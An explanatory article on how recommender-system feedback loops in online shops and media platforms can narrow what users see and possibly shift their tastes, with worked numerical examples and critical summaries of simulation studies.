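# Echo chambers in recommender systems: how feedback loops narrow what users see and want

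## What recommender systems do, and what "echo chamber" means for shopping

A recommender system is software that selects and ranks items for each user by predicting what that user will click or buy. Shops, music services, video sites and social networks all use them. On Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping app, a recommender fills part of the homepage with products the shopper didn't search for. These systems base their predictions on past behaviour, which earlier recommendations helped to shape. Researchers therefore worry that a recommender could show each user less and less of the catalogue and strengthen the tastes it started from. This effect is usually called an "echo chamber", a phrase from writing about politics that needs some adjustment to apply to shopping.

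### One visit to a shop

When a shopper called Ana opens the Taobao app, the catalogue holds far too many items to assess carefully before her screen fills, so the system narrows them down in stages. First, a fast, crude retrieval step cuts billions of items down to thousands of candidates, as Fu, Wu and colleagues explain in *RankGR* (2026). A slower, more accurate ranking model then scores each candidate, typically by estimating the chance that Ana will click on it. Finally, a re-ranking model settles the list as a whole, because the value of each item depends on the others. Once Ana has clicked on a kettle she likes, a second good kettle is worth less to her. The shop can also use re-ranking to pursue other aims, such as the diversity, fairness and income that *E2E-GRec* (2025) mentions. The stages need not be separate programs. *OneTrans-V2* (2026), from ByteDance's e-commerce recommendation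 team, puts retrieval and two rounds of ranking inside a single model, which still has to reduce a catalogue to a short list.

Ana's list has 20 places, and she may well not scroll to the bottom. In *Beyond Independent Predictions*, Zhang, Pei and colleagues (2026) used a week of shopping logs covering 48 million users and 142 million such lists. Users scrolled far enough to see 1.65 billion of the 2.84 billion items on those lists, and they clicked on 35 million. On average, they saw about twelve items per list and clicked about once every four lists. The items a user sees, clicked or not, are that user's exposure.

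What Ana does next, including what she ignores, becomes training data. *OneMall* (2026) reports that at Kuaishou, a Chinese video app that also sells goods, each item shown to a user becomes one training example, labeled with what the user did. Items that are never shown usually produce no example, so ranking models in production learn overwhelmingly from what earlier versions showed, as Fan, Meng and colleagues point out in *From Waste to Discovery* (2026), a paper on Taobao's short-video feed. That feed's ranker scores hundreds of candidates per request, and users never see most of them.

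Fu and colleagues do use some of the unseen items in training. Their model learns to score purchases above clicks, clicks above items the user saw and ignored, and ignored items above those that the ranking stage selected but the app never displayed. All four kinds count as positive examples in another part of the training, but the model still learns to score a product Ana had no chance to consider below one she saw and ignored.

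*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) defines the feedback loop as a cycle in which people's choices determine the data that train the recommender system, and the system's output influences their next choices.

### How clicks become predictions

Shops mostly infer what customers like from behaviour such as clicks and purchases, which is called implicit feedback. Star ratings are explicit feedback, but they carry little information on Taobao because the platform fills in five stars for any buyer who leaves no rating, according to Ge, Zhao and colleagues (2020) in *Understanding Echo Chambers in E-commerce Recommender Systems*. Implicit feedback can also mislead, since a click takes only a second and may reflect nothing more than curiosity, and a purchase depends on income and price as well as taste. When Taobao's RecGPT team (2025) builds a profile of a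 shopper's interests, it leaves out ordinary clicks but keeps purchases, favourites, items added to the cart, searches and long looks at a product page, according to *RecGPT Technical Report*.

Collaborative filtering, the classic way to turn such records into suggestions, recommends items that users with similar histories have chosen. If Ana has bought a tent and a head torch, and many people who bought both went on to buy a camping stove, the system suggests a stove to her without needing a description of what a stove is.

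Modern systems do much the same thing with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that places an item or a user in a space where similar ones lie close together. Real embeddings have many numbers, but this example uses two. A tent is at (0.9, 0.1), a sleeping bag at (0.8, 0.2), a camping stove at (0.7, 0.4) and a frying pan at (0.1, 0.9). If Ana has clicked on the tent and the sleeping bag, the system can place her at their average, (0.85, 0.15). The stove is then about 0.3 away from her and the frying pan about 1.1, so the stove is the better suggestion. Ge and colleagues located Taobao users in this way, averaging over an interaction block, which is a fixed number of consecutive interactions by one user (in their case, 100 clicks or 10 purchases).

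The RecGPT paper criticizes methods of this kind because they "learn clicks from clicks" and so tend to reinforce what similar users have already consumed. RecGPT uses language models to read a shopper's history and describe the interests behind it in words. That may help, but the history still contains purchases that earlier recommendations prompted. The shopper's searches are the part of the history least influenced by the recommender.

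### Where the words come from

In 1995 the technology specialist Nicholas Negroponte predicted a "Daily Me", a newspaper that each reader designs personally. In *Republic.com* (2001), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein asked whether it would be good for democracy. His 2007 essay *Sunstein on the Internet and Political Polarization*, carried by the University of Chicago Law School, describes an experiment on the polarization he feared. Researchers put about 60 people in Colorado into small groups, liberals with liberals and conservatives with conservatives, and had each group discuss three political questions for 15 minutes. In almost every case, people came out with more extreme views, and the members of each group agreed with each other more. Sunstein also mentions collaborative filtering and studies that divide many Amazon customers into "red-state" and "blue-state" camps, but he was interested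 in those customers' beliefs rather than their shopping.

*Republic.com 2.0* (2009) warned of "echo chambers" and "information cocoons". The second term is now common in Chinese research, where it covers the narrowing that the whole feedback loop produces. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who watches several anime clips. The system infers a stronger taste for anime and shows more of it, the user clicks on more of it, and travel and science gradually drop out of the feed.

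The internet activist Eli Pariser coined the term "filter bubble" around 2010 and made it the title of a book in 2011. He shifted the emphasis from people who seek out the like-minded to software that filters for them.

Many writers then used "filter bubble" and "echo chamber" loosely or interchangeably. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes them. It defines a filter bubble as the system's selection of limited content to show, and an echo chamber as a change in the user, whose interest in an item or category is raised or lowered by repeated exposure to it. The paper models this interest as a number that changes with each click or non-click. The distinction is useful because either effect can occur without the other. A shop might show Ana only tents for a month without changing her interest in them. Or it might show her a varied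 list that includes the same brand of trainers every day, until she wants them.

Ge and colleagues applied the definition to online shopping with one change. They dropped the upward and downward directions because they considered consumer tastes too varied to sort into positive and negative. They defined an echo chamber as the reinforcement of users' interests by repeated exposure to similar items or categories, and treated the filter bubble as its possible cause. To look for both, they compared Taobao users who often click recommendations (followers) with those who seldom do (ignorers), and found a tendency towards reinforcement that was clearer in clicks than in purchases.

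### "Polarised" without two poles

Political polarisation can be pictured as people moving towards the ends of a line of opinions. Camping gear and cookware don't sit on such a line, so polarisation has to mean something else in shopping, and it can mean at least three things.

A user's range of interests may shrink, or their leading interest may grow. For example, suppose a shopper's last ten clicks went to camping gear (4), cookware (2), novels (2) and toys (2). If the next ten split 4, 3, 3 and 0, toys have disappeared, but camping gear's share is unchanged. If they instead split 7, 1, 1 and 1, the shopper still visits all four categories, but most clicks now go to camping gear. Counting categories would miss this second change. Both changes tend to lower content diversity, which is how different the items in one list or one stretch of history are from each other.

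The remaining meaning concerns whole groups of users. Shoppers with similar tastes form clusters in the embedding space, and the clusters may move apart. *Mitigating Filter Bubble from the Perspective of Community Detection* (2025) warns of "multipolarization", in which the feedback loop separates many communities of users and items from one another. On Taobao, Ge and colleagues used a statistical criterion to set the number of clusters and found 20 to 24 for clicks and 9 to 11 for purchases. This meaning is the closest to the political one, but it doesn't imply that any one person's shopping has narrowed, because groups can separate while each member goes on buying as many kinds of thing as before.

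### Three shoppers

It is also easy to confuse one person buying a narrower range of things with different people buying more similar things. Suppose Ana and two other customers, Ben and Chloe, each make six purchases a month. The table shows a starting month and two ways their purchases might change.

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Sales across the shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 camping, 2 novels | 4 cookware, 2 novels | 4 toys, 2 novels | camping 4, cookware 4, toys 4, novels 6 |
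| Specialists | 6 camping | 6 cookware | 6 toys | camping 6, cookware 6, toys 6, novels 0 |
| Bestsellers | 2 camping, 2 cookware, 2 novels | 2 camping, 2 cookware, 2 novels | 2 camping, 2 cookware, 2 novels | camping 6, cookware 6, toys 0, novels 6 |

Individual diversity is the breadth of what one user consumes. It falls from two categories to one if the three customers become specialists, and rises to three if they all turn to bestsellers. Homogenisation means that different users' consumption becomes more alike. The specialists no longer have anything in common, whereas the bestseller buyers have identical baskets. The bestseller outcome therefore looks better than the specialist one when judged only by Ana's range, and worse when judged only by the overlap between customers.

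Collective diversity is a separate measure of how evenly all users' combined consumption is spread over the catalogue. Here it falls by the same amount in both cases, since three categories end up with six sales each and one with none. The shop therefore can't tell from its sales totals how any individual customer's purchases have changed. The bestseller row is a small example of what Barlacchi and colleagues call the diversity paradox, in which each person's consumption broadens while everyone's combined consumption becomes more concentrated.

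In *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024) used a simulation to separate how varied each user's consumption is from how much users differ from one another. Compared with no recommendations, recommendations based on past consumption pulled users towards the same popular items and barely changed how varied the average user's consumption was. They say this weakens the filter bubble, which they define as the ratio of differences between users to variety within each user's consumption. Jiang and colleagues define a filter bubble only by how limited the displayed content is, so under their definition the same result would not show whether the bubble had weakened. Studies that seem to disagree about filter bubbles sometimes measure different things.

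### Why narrowing might matter

The most obvious harm is that shoppers miss products. Fan and colleagues report that only 6.2% of what users see in Taobao's video feed comes from categories they have not encountered recently. Ana cannot want a product she has never come across, and she will not notice that it is missing.

Ana may also lose some control over her own tastes, which is harder to notice. If repeatedly seeing products changes what she likes, then her clicks partly measure the effect of the display, and the shop can no longer treat them as independent evidence that it judged her tastes well. The shop could also move customers towards profitable goods without any of them having decided to change. The extent of this effect has to be measured, and a narrow list of recommendations isn't enough to establish it.

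Sellers can lose as well. The RecGPT team describe a "Matthew effect", in which exposure goes to merchants who already have it. Barlacchi and colleagues report an extreme case from a simulation based on Amazon purchase histories, using an algorithm that concentrates demand unusually strongly. When simulated shoppers took 80% of their choices from recommendations instead of 20%, purchases of the top seller, coffee, rose 36%, while purchases of an electrical outlet fell 86%.

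But a narrow list can simply be a good match. In the simulation by Anwar and colleagues, an item's value to a user is its quality minus the distance between its genre and the user's taste. When the 1,000 simulated users received accurate information about genre, they chose from a narrower range than they did with no recommendations, because they could find what suited them. The model holds tastes fixed, so it cannot show whether exposure would have changed them, but it does show that a narrower range can serve users well. Anwar and colleagues decline to call filter bubbles good or bad in general and would judge them case by case.

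An expectant parent wants a shop to recommend prams and cots for a month, but the same recommendations would be useless two years later. Telling whether narrow recommendations are useful requires knowing what the shopper would have picked from a wider selection.

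## How a recommender narrows what it shows, even when tastes stay fixed

A recommender can narrow what Ana sees without changing what she likes. It learns mostly from her responses to products it has already shown her, and gives higher scores to products like the ones she clicked. The next list has only 20 places, so products with slightly lower scores drop out and Ana can't click on them. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) warns that this cycle makes popular items steadily more dominant and leaves disadvantaged groups of users with worse and worse recommendations.

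### A small difference in click rates

Suppose Ana clicks on 12% of the camping gear she sees and 10% of the cookware, and that these rates never change. The shop starts by showing her 500 products of each kind, and she clicks on 60 camping products and 50 cookware products. It then divides the next 1,000 showings in proportion to those clicks, which gives camping 60/110, or 55%. In this second round she clicks on about 65 camping products and 45 cookware products, so camping's share rises to 59% in the third.

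Each round multiplies the odds of camping to cookware by 12/10, or 1.2. The odds start even, so after n rounds they are 1.2ⁿ to 1, and camping's share of exposure is 1.2ⁿ/(1 + 1.2ⁿ). This share is 86% after 10 rounds and 97% after 20. Ana still likes cookware almost as much as camping gear, but by round 20 cookware makes up fewer than 3 in every 100 products she sees.

The shop gains very little from narrowing what Ana sees. After twenty rounds, she clicks on just under 12% of the products she is shown, up from 11% at the start, but nearly all the cookware has disappeared from her recommendations.

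Camping's share keeps growing because the shop counts clicks without adjusting for how often it shows each kind of item. By round 10, camping gets most of the clicks largely because it fills most of the list. If the shop divided clicks by showings, it would get click rates of 12% and 10% every round, and splitting the list in proportion to those rates would keep camping at 55%.

Correct click rates don't solve the problem, though, because a ranking model normally fills the list with the highest-scoring items instead of sharing out places in proportion to scores. A shop that had Ana's exact click rates, and showed her only the kind of item she clicks on more, would drop cookware after the first round. Jiang and colleagues similarly found that the loop ran fastest in simulated systems given the user's exact interests, although in their model those interests also shifted with each click.

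The table shows camping's share of exposure under five rules. The click rates are the same throughout.

| How the shop divides the next round's exposure | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the last round's clicks | 55% | 86% | 97% |
| In proportion to all clicks so far | 55% | 63% | 66% |
| 90% by the last round's clicks, 10% split evenly | 54% | 73% | 77% |
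| In proportion to click rates | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Everything to the kind with the higher click rate | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Using all the clicks so far slows the loop because each new round is a smaller part of the total. Camping's share keeps rising, but it would take more than 10,000 rounds to reach 86%. But the shop would also respond slowly if Ana's tastes changed.

Random exploration, in which the shop shows some products regardless of their scores, limits this narrowing. If the shop splits a tenth of exposure evenly, camping's share stops rising at about 77%, because the even split then returns as much exposure to cookware each round as the click-based rule takes away.

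New products can interrupt the loop only if the shop gives them some initial exposure. Under the first rule in the table, a category with no clicks gets no exposure, however much Ana would like it. Suppose that after round 10 the shop gives novels 5% of a single round's exposure, and Ana clicks on 15% of the novels she sees. Novels overtake camping 13 rounds later, and the list begins to narrow towards novels instead. Jiang and colleagues suggest growing the catalogue at least in proportion to time, so that the system can limit how often it shows any one item.

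### Why the system doesn't correct itself

A recommender corrects overestimates more easily than underestimates. It shows an overrated product often, so the score falls when users ignore it, but it stops showing an underrated product and collects no evidence that the score was wrong. Suppose Ana would click on a particular stove 12% of the time, and the shop shows it to her ten times. There is a 28% chance that she never clicks. If the shop then drops the stove, it will never find out that the stove was one of the better suggestions.

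*Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on a short-video platform with billions of users that gives an idea of how much a working recommender misses. The researchers divided both users and videos into separate groups, so that attention a video got in one group could not help it in the other. One group of users got the normal recommender, and the other got the same recommender with some places reserved for new and little-watched videos. A video lost access to the reserved places once it had collected enough positive responses, and the researchers counted only what happened to it afterwards.

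In the group with reserved places, 119% more videos got over 100 positive responses within a week, and 54% more passed 10 million over three months. The normal recommender had therefore been leaving out videos that huge audiences would have liked. Some of the gain, however, came from creators in that group, who responded by making more videos that did well.

An item can also disappear from the data. Zeng, Yeung and colleagues (2015), in *Modeling mutual feedback between users and recommender systems*, simulated this with film choices from Netflix and MovieLens, a film-rating website. Each round replaced every user's oldest choice with a new one from a list of 20 recommendations, where films near the top were more likely to be picked. The recommender used only the current set of choices. The simulated users had no tastes beyond their starting histories.

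The researchers measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all items are equally popular and approaches 1 as popularity concentrates in a single item. Under a standard form of collaborative filtering, the coefficient rose from 0.67 to 0.88 for MovieLens and from 0.82 to 0.95 for Netflix. A version that favoured obscure films lowered it to about 0.3 for both. But when the researchers switched to that version after concentration had set in, it reversed the concentration only partly. Films that had lost their last user had no data left, so the recommender could not bring them back.

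### The pull towards bestsellers

So far, the shop has narrowed Ana's list using only her own clicks. Collaborative filtering also uses other people's purchases, which pulls her list towards products many people have already bought. In *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, Fleder and Hosanagar (2009) showed how this works with a model of two products.

In a simple model, a shop sells a white kettle and a black one. Without recommendations, each customer buys the white kettle with probability p. The shop recommends whichever kettle has sold more, and each customer accepts the recommendation with probability r. The next customer buys the white kettle with probability p(1 − r) + r if white is ahead, and p(1 − r) if black is ahead. The model starts with one sale of each kettle, and p and r never change.

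With p at 70% and r at 50%, white's share of sales eventually settles at 85% about 73% of the time and at 35% about 27% of the time. In the second case, the kettle that only 30% of customers would have chosen for themselves ends up with 65% of the market because it happened to sell well early on. Luck matters less when customers have a strong preference and the recommender is weaker. If p is 90% and r is 25%, white always ends up with about 93% of sales.

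Concentration doesn't always increase in this model. With p at 60% and r at 25%, white ends up with either 70% or 45% of sales, and a 45–55 split is more even than the original 60–40. Fleder and Hosanagar calculated that concentration rises on average for most combinations of p and r.

They then built a more realistic simulation with 50 shoppers and 50 products on a map. Shoppers prefer products close to their position, which never changes. At first they know mainly the mainstream products in the centre and a few near themselves. A recommendation makes a shopper permanently aware of a product and briefly more likely to buy it.

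One of the recommenders they tested suggests whatever is most popular among similar shoppers. Over 1,000 runs, it raised the average Gini coefficient of sales from 0.72 to 0.81 and reduced the number of different products the average shopper bought from 1.67 to 1.47. Another recommender scores products lower if they are popular across the whole shop. It raised the Gini coefficient only to 0.74, and the average shopper bought 1.83 different products instead of 1.67. This second result is an early example of the diversity paradox, in which shoppers discover products that are new to them, but many discover the same ones.

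Some changes to the set-up reverse the result. The recommender that gives popular products less weight made sales slightly less concentrated when recommendations only informed shoppers and gave products no extra push, and also when shoppers had a strong desire for variety. A list of the shop's five bestsellers produced a Gini coefficient of 0.85, higher than either recommender, so a shop that replaced such a list with personal recommendations would spread its sales more widely. Real shops can also differ from the model. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) summarises a randomised trial at an online music store in which most of the recommenders increased sales diversity.

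### Retraining on data the recommender shaped

Fleder and Hosanagar compared shops with and without recommendations. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017), Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt asked what repeated retraining adds. They call it "algorithmic confounding" when a model treats clicks as evidence of taste even though earlier recommendations influenced them.

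The simulation has 100 users with fixed tastes. At every step, each user picks one item, and ten new items enter the catalogue. The choice depends on how much the user expects to like an item and how high it appears on the list. Users judge items well but imperfectly, and never pick the same item twice. The system mixes new items in with the recommended ones to represent things people find by themselves.

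The researchers compared four ordinary recommenders with two benchmarks. The ordinary ones ranked items by overall popularity, by how well they matched the user's profile, by what the user's friends had chosen, or by matrix factorisation, a form of collaborative filtering that learns embeddings from past choices. One benchmark ranked items at random, and the other, the "ideal" recommender, ranked them by how much each user would enjoy them. In one set of runs, the system collected data for 50 steps, trained once and then ran for another 50. In the other, it collected data for 10 steps and then retrained at each of the remaining 90.

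To measure homogenisation, the researchers paired each user with the most similar other user and calculated the Jaccard index of their choices, which is the number of items both users chose divided by the number that at least one of them chose. Two users with 20 items each and 5 in common have an overlap of 5/35, or 14%. Similar users should overlap somewhat, so the researchers compared each pair's overlap with what it would have been under the ideal recommender.

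After a single round of training, the overlap between users' choices rose slightly above the ideal level and then returned to it. With repeated training, the overlap rose above the ideal under all four ordinary recommenders and kept growing, without a matching gain in users' enjoyment of their choices. Users who lost the most enjoyment tended to be those whose choices became most like their partner's. Since tastes were fixed in both sets of runs, the lasting effect came from retraining.

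The paper concludes that such systems lead users to consume a narrower range of items, but overlap between users can't show that any individual's range has narrowed. Every user in the simulation picks a new item at every step, so each finishes with 100 different items whichever recommender is running. Those items may be more similar to one another, but the Jaccard index doesn't measure that.

The result also depends on how the researchers formed the pairs. *T-RECS* (2021), which presents a software toolkit for such simulations, reports a replication with 400 runs per recommender and broadly similar results. Like the original, it paired users whom the recommender represented as similar. In *Simulation as Experiment*, Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021) instead paired users by their true tastes, which meant changing one line in several hundred lines of code. Matrix factorisation and profile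 matching then produced less overlap than the ideal recommender. A model tends to recommend the same items to users it represents as similar, so pairing users that way is likely to increase the measured overlap. However, Chaney and colleagues also found excess overlap between randomly paired users, which this objection doesn't explain.

Winecoff and colleagues also discuss a 2020 simulation by Aridor, Goncalves and Sikdar in which recommendations keep individual users from narrowing what they consume, but make different users more alike. The simulated users are wary of risk and judge unfamiliar items partly by what they have already tried, so without recommendations each gradually settles on similar items.

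### Users who accept everything

Noordeh, Levin and colleagues (2020), in *Echo Chambers in Collaborative Filtering Based Recommendation Systems*, studied how the variety of a system's recommendations to each user changes over time. They trained a matrix factorisation model on 94,157 ratings by 1,000 MovieLens users and had it recommend 100 new films to each simulated user. The simulated users watched every film and gave it exactly the rating the model predicted. The researchers added those ratings to the data, retrained the model and repeated the process 40 times.

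Each film has a score for how well each of 1,128 descriptive tags, such as "futuristic" and "humorous", fits it. These scores place the films in a space, and the content diversity of a list is the average distance between its films in that space. Diversity was 6.75 before the simulated recommendations began and fell to 6.30 by the tenth round. One user's recommendations varied widely at first, but by round 40 they had concentrated on tags such as "sci-fi" and "war".

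The fall is far too large to be chance, but it is only about 7%, and the simulation needed a lot of viewing to produce it. By round 10 each user had watched 1,000 recommended films, having started with an average of 94 ratings. The assumption that users always agree with the predicted rating matters even more, because it meant the model was retraining on its own output. A real viewer who disliked yet another war film could give it one star.

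Noordeh and colleagues also tested whether one user could escape the echo chamber by changing only their own ratings. They used two numerical search methods to find ratings that would make the recommendations more varied, and also tried giving high ratings to films very unlike the user's past viewing and to films picked at random. Nothing made a significant difference, and they concluded that escape was infeasible. A few failed searches are not enough to support that conclusion. The simulated user also kept watching everything the system recommended, which ruled out the most obvious way to escape.

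In *Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2022) analyze a mathematical model in which the system recommends only from the categories of the last few items in a user's history. If the user takes only recommended items, a category that drops out of that recent history can never return. Eventually the user is left with a single category permanently.

Recommendations can narrow quickly when the system uses only a user's last two purchases. Suppose Ana likes camping gear and cookware equally, her last two purchases were a tent and a frying pan, and the system is equally likely to recommend either kind next. Half the time, her next purchase is the same kind as her latest one, and the other kind disappears from her history. The chance that both kinds are still there after ten more purchases is about 1 in 1,000. A longer history delays this outcome but doesn't prevent it.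 Which kind remains depends only on chance, because Ana has no preference between them.

The trap disappears if the user sometimes chooses independently of the recommendations and has at least a small chance of picking from any category. Ana may still see only camping gear for long stretches, especially if she rarely looks beyond the recommendations, but these stretches can always end. When she searches for a saucepan and buys one, cookware is back in her history and the system can recommend it again.

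## How repeated exposure can change what a user wants

Ana could bring cookware back into her recommendations because she still liked it enough to search for a saucepan. If months of seeing camping gear had also reduced her interest in cooking, she wouldn't have searched, and the loop would have continued.

Researchers have built several mathematical models of how exposure might change tastes. The models differ on whether people come to want what they see or only what they click on, and one explains narrowing without any change in taste.

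### Interest that grows with each click

Jiang and colleagues represent a user's interest in an item or category as a number that can be positive or negative. In their simulations, a user with interest μ clicks with probability 1/(1 + e^−μ). An interest of 0 gives a 50% chance of a click, 2 gives 88% and −2 gives 12%. Each time the system shows the item, interest rises by a small step if the user clicks and falls by the same step if not.

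Suppose each click raises Ana's interest in a type of product by 0.1, and each item she ignores lowers it by 0.1. Her interest in camping gear starts at 0.4, so she clicks on it 60% of the time. One click raises her interest to 0.5 and her chance of clicking to 62%, and a second raises them to 0.6 and 65%. If she then ignores a tent, her interest drops back to 0.5. On average, the first showing raises her interest by 0.6 × 0.1 − 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.02. If her interest in cookware starts at −0.4, she clicks on it 40% of the time, and the first showing lowers her interest by 0.02 on average. With repeated showings, the two interests move apart on average, and faster as the gap widens.

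Luck still matters early on. If Ana's interest in camping gear starts at 0.4, it has about a 90% chance of eventually growing without limit and a 10% chance of falling instead after she ignores a run of tents. Luck matters less when the steps are smaller. With a step of 0.01, the largest in the paper's simulation, her interest almost certainly rises, and her chance of clicking typically goes from 60% to 66% after 100 showings, 74% after 200 and 91% after 400.

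With these numbers, interest rises on average only if the user clicks more than half the time, but the shoppers in Zhang and colleagues' logs clicked on about 2% of the items they saw. At that rate, Ana would lose interest in almost everything the shop showed her. A realistic version for a shop would have to give a click far more weight than a non-click.

### When interest runs away and when it settles

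Jiang and colleagues call a user's interests degenerate if they drift arbitrarily far from where they started. They measure the drift by squaring the change in interest for each item, adding up the squares and taking the square root. Interests are "strongly degenerate" if this distance eventually passes any given limit and stays above it. They are "weakly degenerate" if the distance passes every limit at some point but may fall back afterward.

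The paper proves that weak degeneracy occurs under two mild conditions: the system keeps showing the item, and there is some level of interest above which a further rise is always possible and below which a further fall is always possible. Strong degeneracy also requires a limit on how much interest can change per showing. In addition, very high interest must rise on average by at least some fixed amount per showing, and very low interest must fall on average.

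The weak condition is too easy to meet to be very informative about real users. In the simulation, each item has its own step, drawn at random between −0.01 and 0.01, so for about half the items a click lowers interest and a non-click raises it. Interest in such an item always tends back towards zero. With a step of −0.01, interest would take more than 10²⁰ showings to climb from 0 to 1, yet it still counts as weakly degenerate because it would eventually reach 1. The paper applies its strong result to every item in the simulation, but the result holds only for items with a positive step.

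In a simpler version of the model, with no randomness, each showing multiplies the user's interest by (1 + k) and adds a constant b. If k is 0.1 and b is 0, an interest of 1 grows to 1.1, then 1.21, and reaches 6.7 after 20 showings. If k is −0.1 and b is 0.05, the same interest falls to 0.95, then 0.905, and settles at 0.5. The sign of k therefore matters more than anything the shop does, because it determines whether strong interest keeps growing or fades. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that how real users' interests change is usually unknown.

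In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) object that nobody develops unlimited interest in one kind of content. Jiang and colleagues partly anticipated this by showing that their results also hold when interest has a maximum and a minimum. Interest then keeps approaching one of those limits, which in the simulation means a click probability approaching 0% or 100%. But a click probability near 100% is hardly more believable than unlimited interest, because it means that a shopper eventually clicks on every tent she sees.

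### Which recommenders speed up the drift

Jiang and colleagues simulated one user and 100 items, with five items shown in each of 5,000 rounds, and compared five ways of choosing what to show. One chose at random, and two were bandit algorithms, which balance showing items that have done well against trying items they have little data on. Thompson sampling draws a plausible click rate for each item from the evidence so far and shows the items with the highest draws. UCB gives a bonus to items it has rarely shown and starts with those it has never shown. The other two methods used information that no shop has. The "oracle" used the user's exact interest in each item, and the "optimal oracle" used the size of each item's step.

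Interests drifted fastest under the optimal oracle, followed by the oracle, Thompson sampling, UCB and random choice. Under every method except random choice, both the user's strongest interests and the items shown soon narrowed to about five, the number displayed at a time. The optimal oracle ignored current interest, so it also kept showing some items that the user liked less and less.

Exploring by adding a little random noise to the oracle's rankings made interests drift faster, because the noise uncovered items whose appeal grew more quickly than that of the user's original favourites. More noise slowed the drift, but even choosing items at random didn't stop it, because in this model interest in any item with a positive step drifts if the user sees it often enough.

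### When the system's estimate and the user's taste push each other

In Jiang and colleagues' model, Ana's response to a tent reveals nothing about her interest in a stove. Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021) point out in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* that collaborative filtering depends on such connections between items. Their model is based on matrix factorisation. It multiplies the corresponding numbers in a user's and an item's embeddings and adds the results to get a score, then converts the score into a predicted chance of a click using the same formula as before.

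Suppose Ana's numbers are (0.5, −0.2), while the tent and the stove are still at (0.9, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.4). The tent scores 0.43, for a predicted click chance of 61%, and the stove scores 0.27. When Ana clicks on the tent, the system moves her numbers towards the tent's in proportion to how far the prediction fell short. With a learning rate of 1, they become (0.85, −0.16). The tent's score rises to 0.75, and the stove's doubles to 0.53 even though the system hasn't shown her one. Items with higher scores are more likely to appear next.

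The system observes only whether the user responded to the item it showed. If the user's tastes were fixed, the predictions would gradually become accurate and the updates would average out. Kalimeris and colleagues assume instead that users respond slightly more positively than predicted to items with positive scores, and slightly more negatively to items with negative scores. They call this difference drift. It is largest for moderate scores and fades for extreme ones, where the user already has a firm opinion. The table shows the drift for a user whose sensitivity is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

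| Item's score | Predicted chance of a click | Actual chance of a click |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 15% |
| −0.5 | 38% | 21% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 79% |
| 1 | 73% | 85% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 88.6% |

At a score of 0.5, the system predicts 62 clicks per 100 showings but gets 79, so it raises the score. The user again clicks more than predicted at the higher score, and the system raises it again. With unpopular items, the user clicks less than predicted, and the system repeatedly lowers the score.

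The user and the system could both stop changing only at a point where the system's predictions matched the user's behaviour. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that there is exactly one such point if the items are varied enough. At that point, all the user's numbers are zero and the system expects a 50% response to every item. The point is unstable, so a user who starts with any leaning moves away from it, and the overall size of the user's numbers increases with every average update.

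This proves that amplification never stops, but it can become extremely slow. In the simplest case, the system has one item with a starting score of 0.5, a learning rate of 1 and a user with sensitivity 0.5. The predicted chance of a click climbs from 62% to 81% in ten updates, but it takes about 115 updates to reach 90% and more than 5,000 to reach 95%.

The researchers also ran simulations that started from the ratings of the 50 most active users in each of two datasets, MovieLens for films and Yahoo for songs. Over 750 updates, predicted responses moved towards the extremes, and the system increasingly recommended the 5% of items that had matched each user best at the start. Only the starting point came from real ratings, and the later changes resulted from the drift the researchers had assumed.

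That assumption is the weakest part of the model. It defines the user's behaviour in terms of the system's estimate, so a user with zero sensitivity would agree with the estimate exactly, however wrong it was. Curmei and colleagues raise a related objection, that in the model the estimate changes the user's tastes directly, when in reality it could only do so through what the system shows. The paper reports an experiment on Facebook with 37,000 users in each group, but it tested a remedy and did not measure whether anyone's tastes had drifted.

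### Tastes pulled towards whatever the shop shows

In the models so far, showing Ana products she dislikes makes her dislike them more. Psychologists have evidence for an opposite effect, the "mere exposure effect", in which people tend to like things more simply because they have seen them before.

Curmei and colleagues describe an experiment in which people repeatedly saw pictures of invented but plausible products with different proportions. Each extra viewing raised people's ratings of how attractive those proportions were by an average of 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. When the display drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was, the gain was only 0.03 points. If the effect works this way in online shops, products that a user barely notices while scrolling could influence them more than products that stand out as new.

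Curmei and colleagues model the effect by moving the user's taste a fixed fraction of the way towards each item shown, whether or not the user clicks. If that fraction is 10%, ten showings of the same item move the taste 65% of the way to it. Taste can never overshoot the item, so it can't grow without limit.

Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, use a similar rule, but the fraction shrinks over time because people's first experiences tend to shape their tastes most. They combine it with a recommender that assumes tastes are fixed. The long-run outcome depends mainly on how strongly the recommender exploits what it has learned, which a parameter called *a* controls. If one item scores 0.3 higher than another, the recommender shows both equally often when *a* is 0, and shows the first about 11 times as often as the second when *a* is 8.

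When a is 0, the recommender shows every item equally often, and every user's taste ends up at the average of the catalogue, wherever it began. When a is very large, the recommender soon settles on the item that seems to suit the user best, and the user gradually comes to prefer it. Users who start with different tastes can end up in separate groups, each preferring a different item.

The change between these outcomes can be abrupt. In one example with three items, users with three different starting tastes all reached the same end point when a was 7, but different ones when a was 8. The paper proves that there is only one end point if a is less than 2 divided by the square of a number measuring the overall size of the items' embeddings. In this example that limit is 1, far below the value at which the users' end points split.

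With low exploitation, the model implies that a shop showing random products would eventually give all its customers identical tastes, which is hard to believe. It produces this result because its users have no lasting preferences to return to. Heavy exploitation keeps users' tastes different only because it keeps showing them different things.

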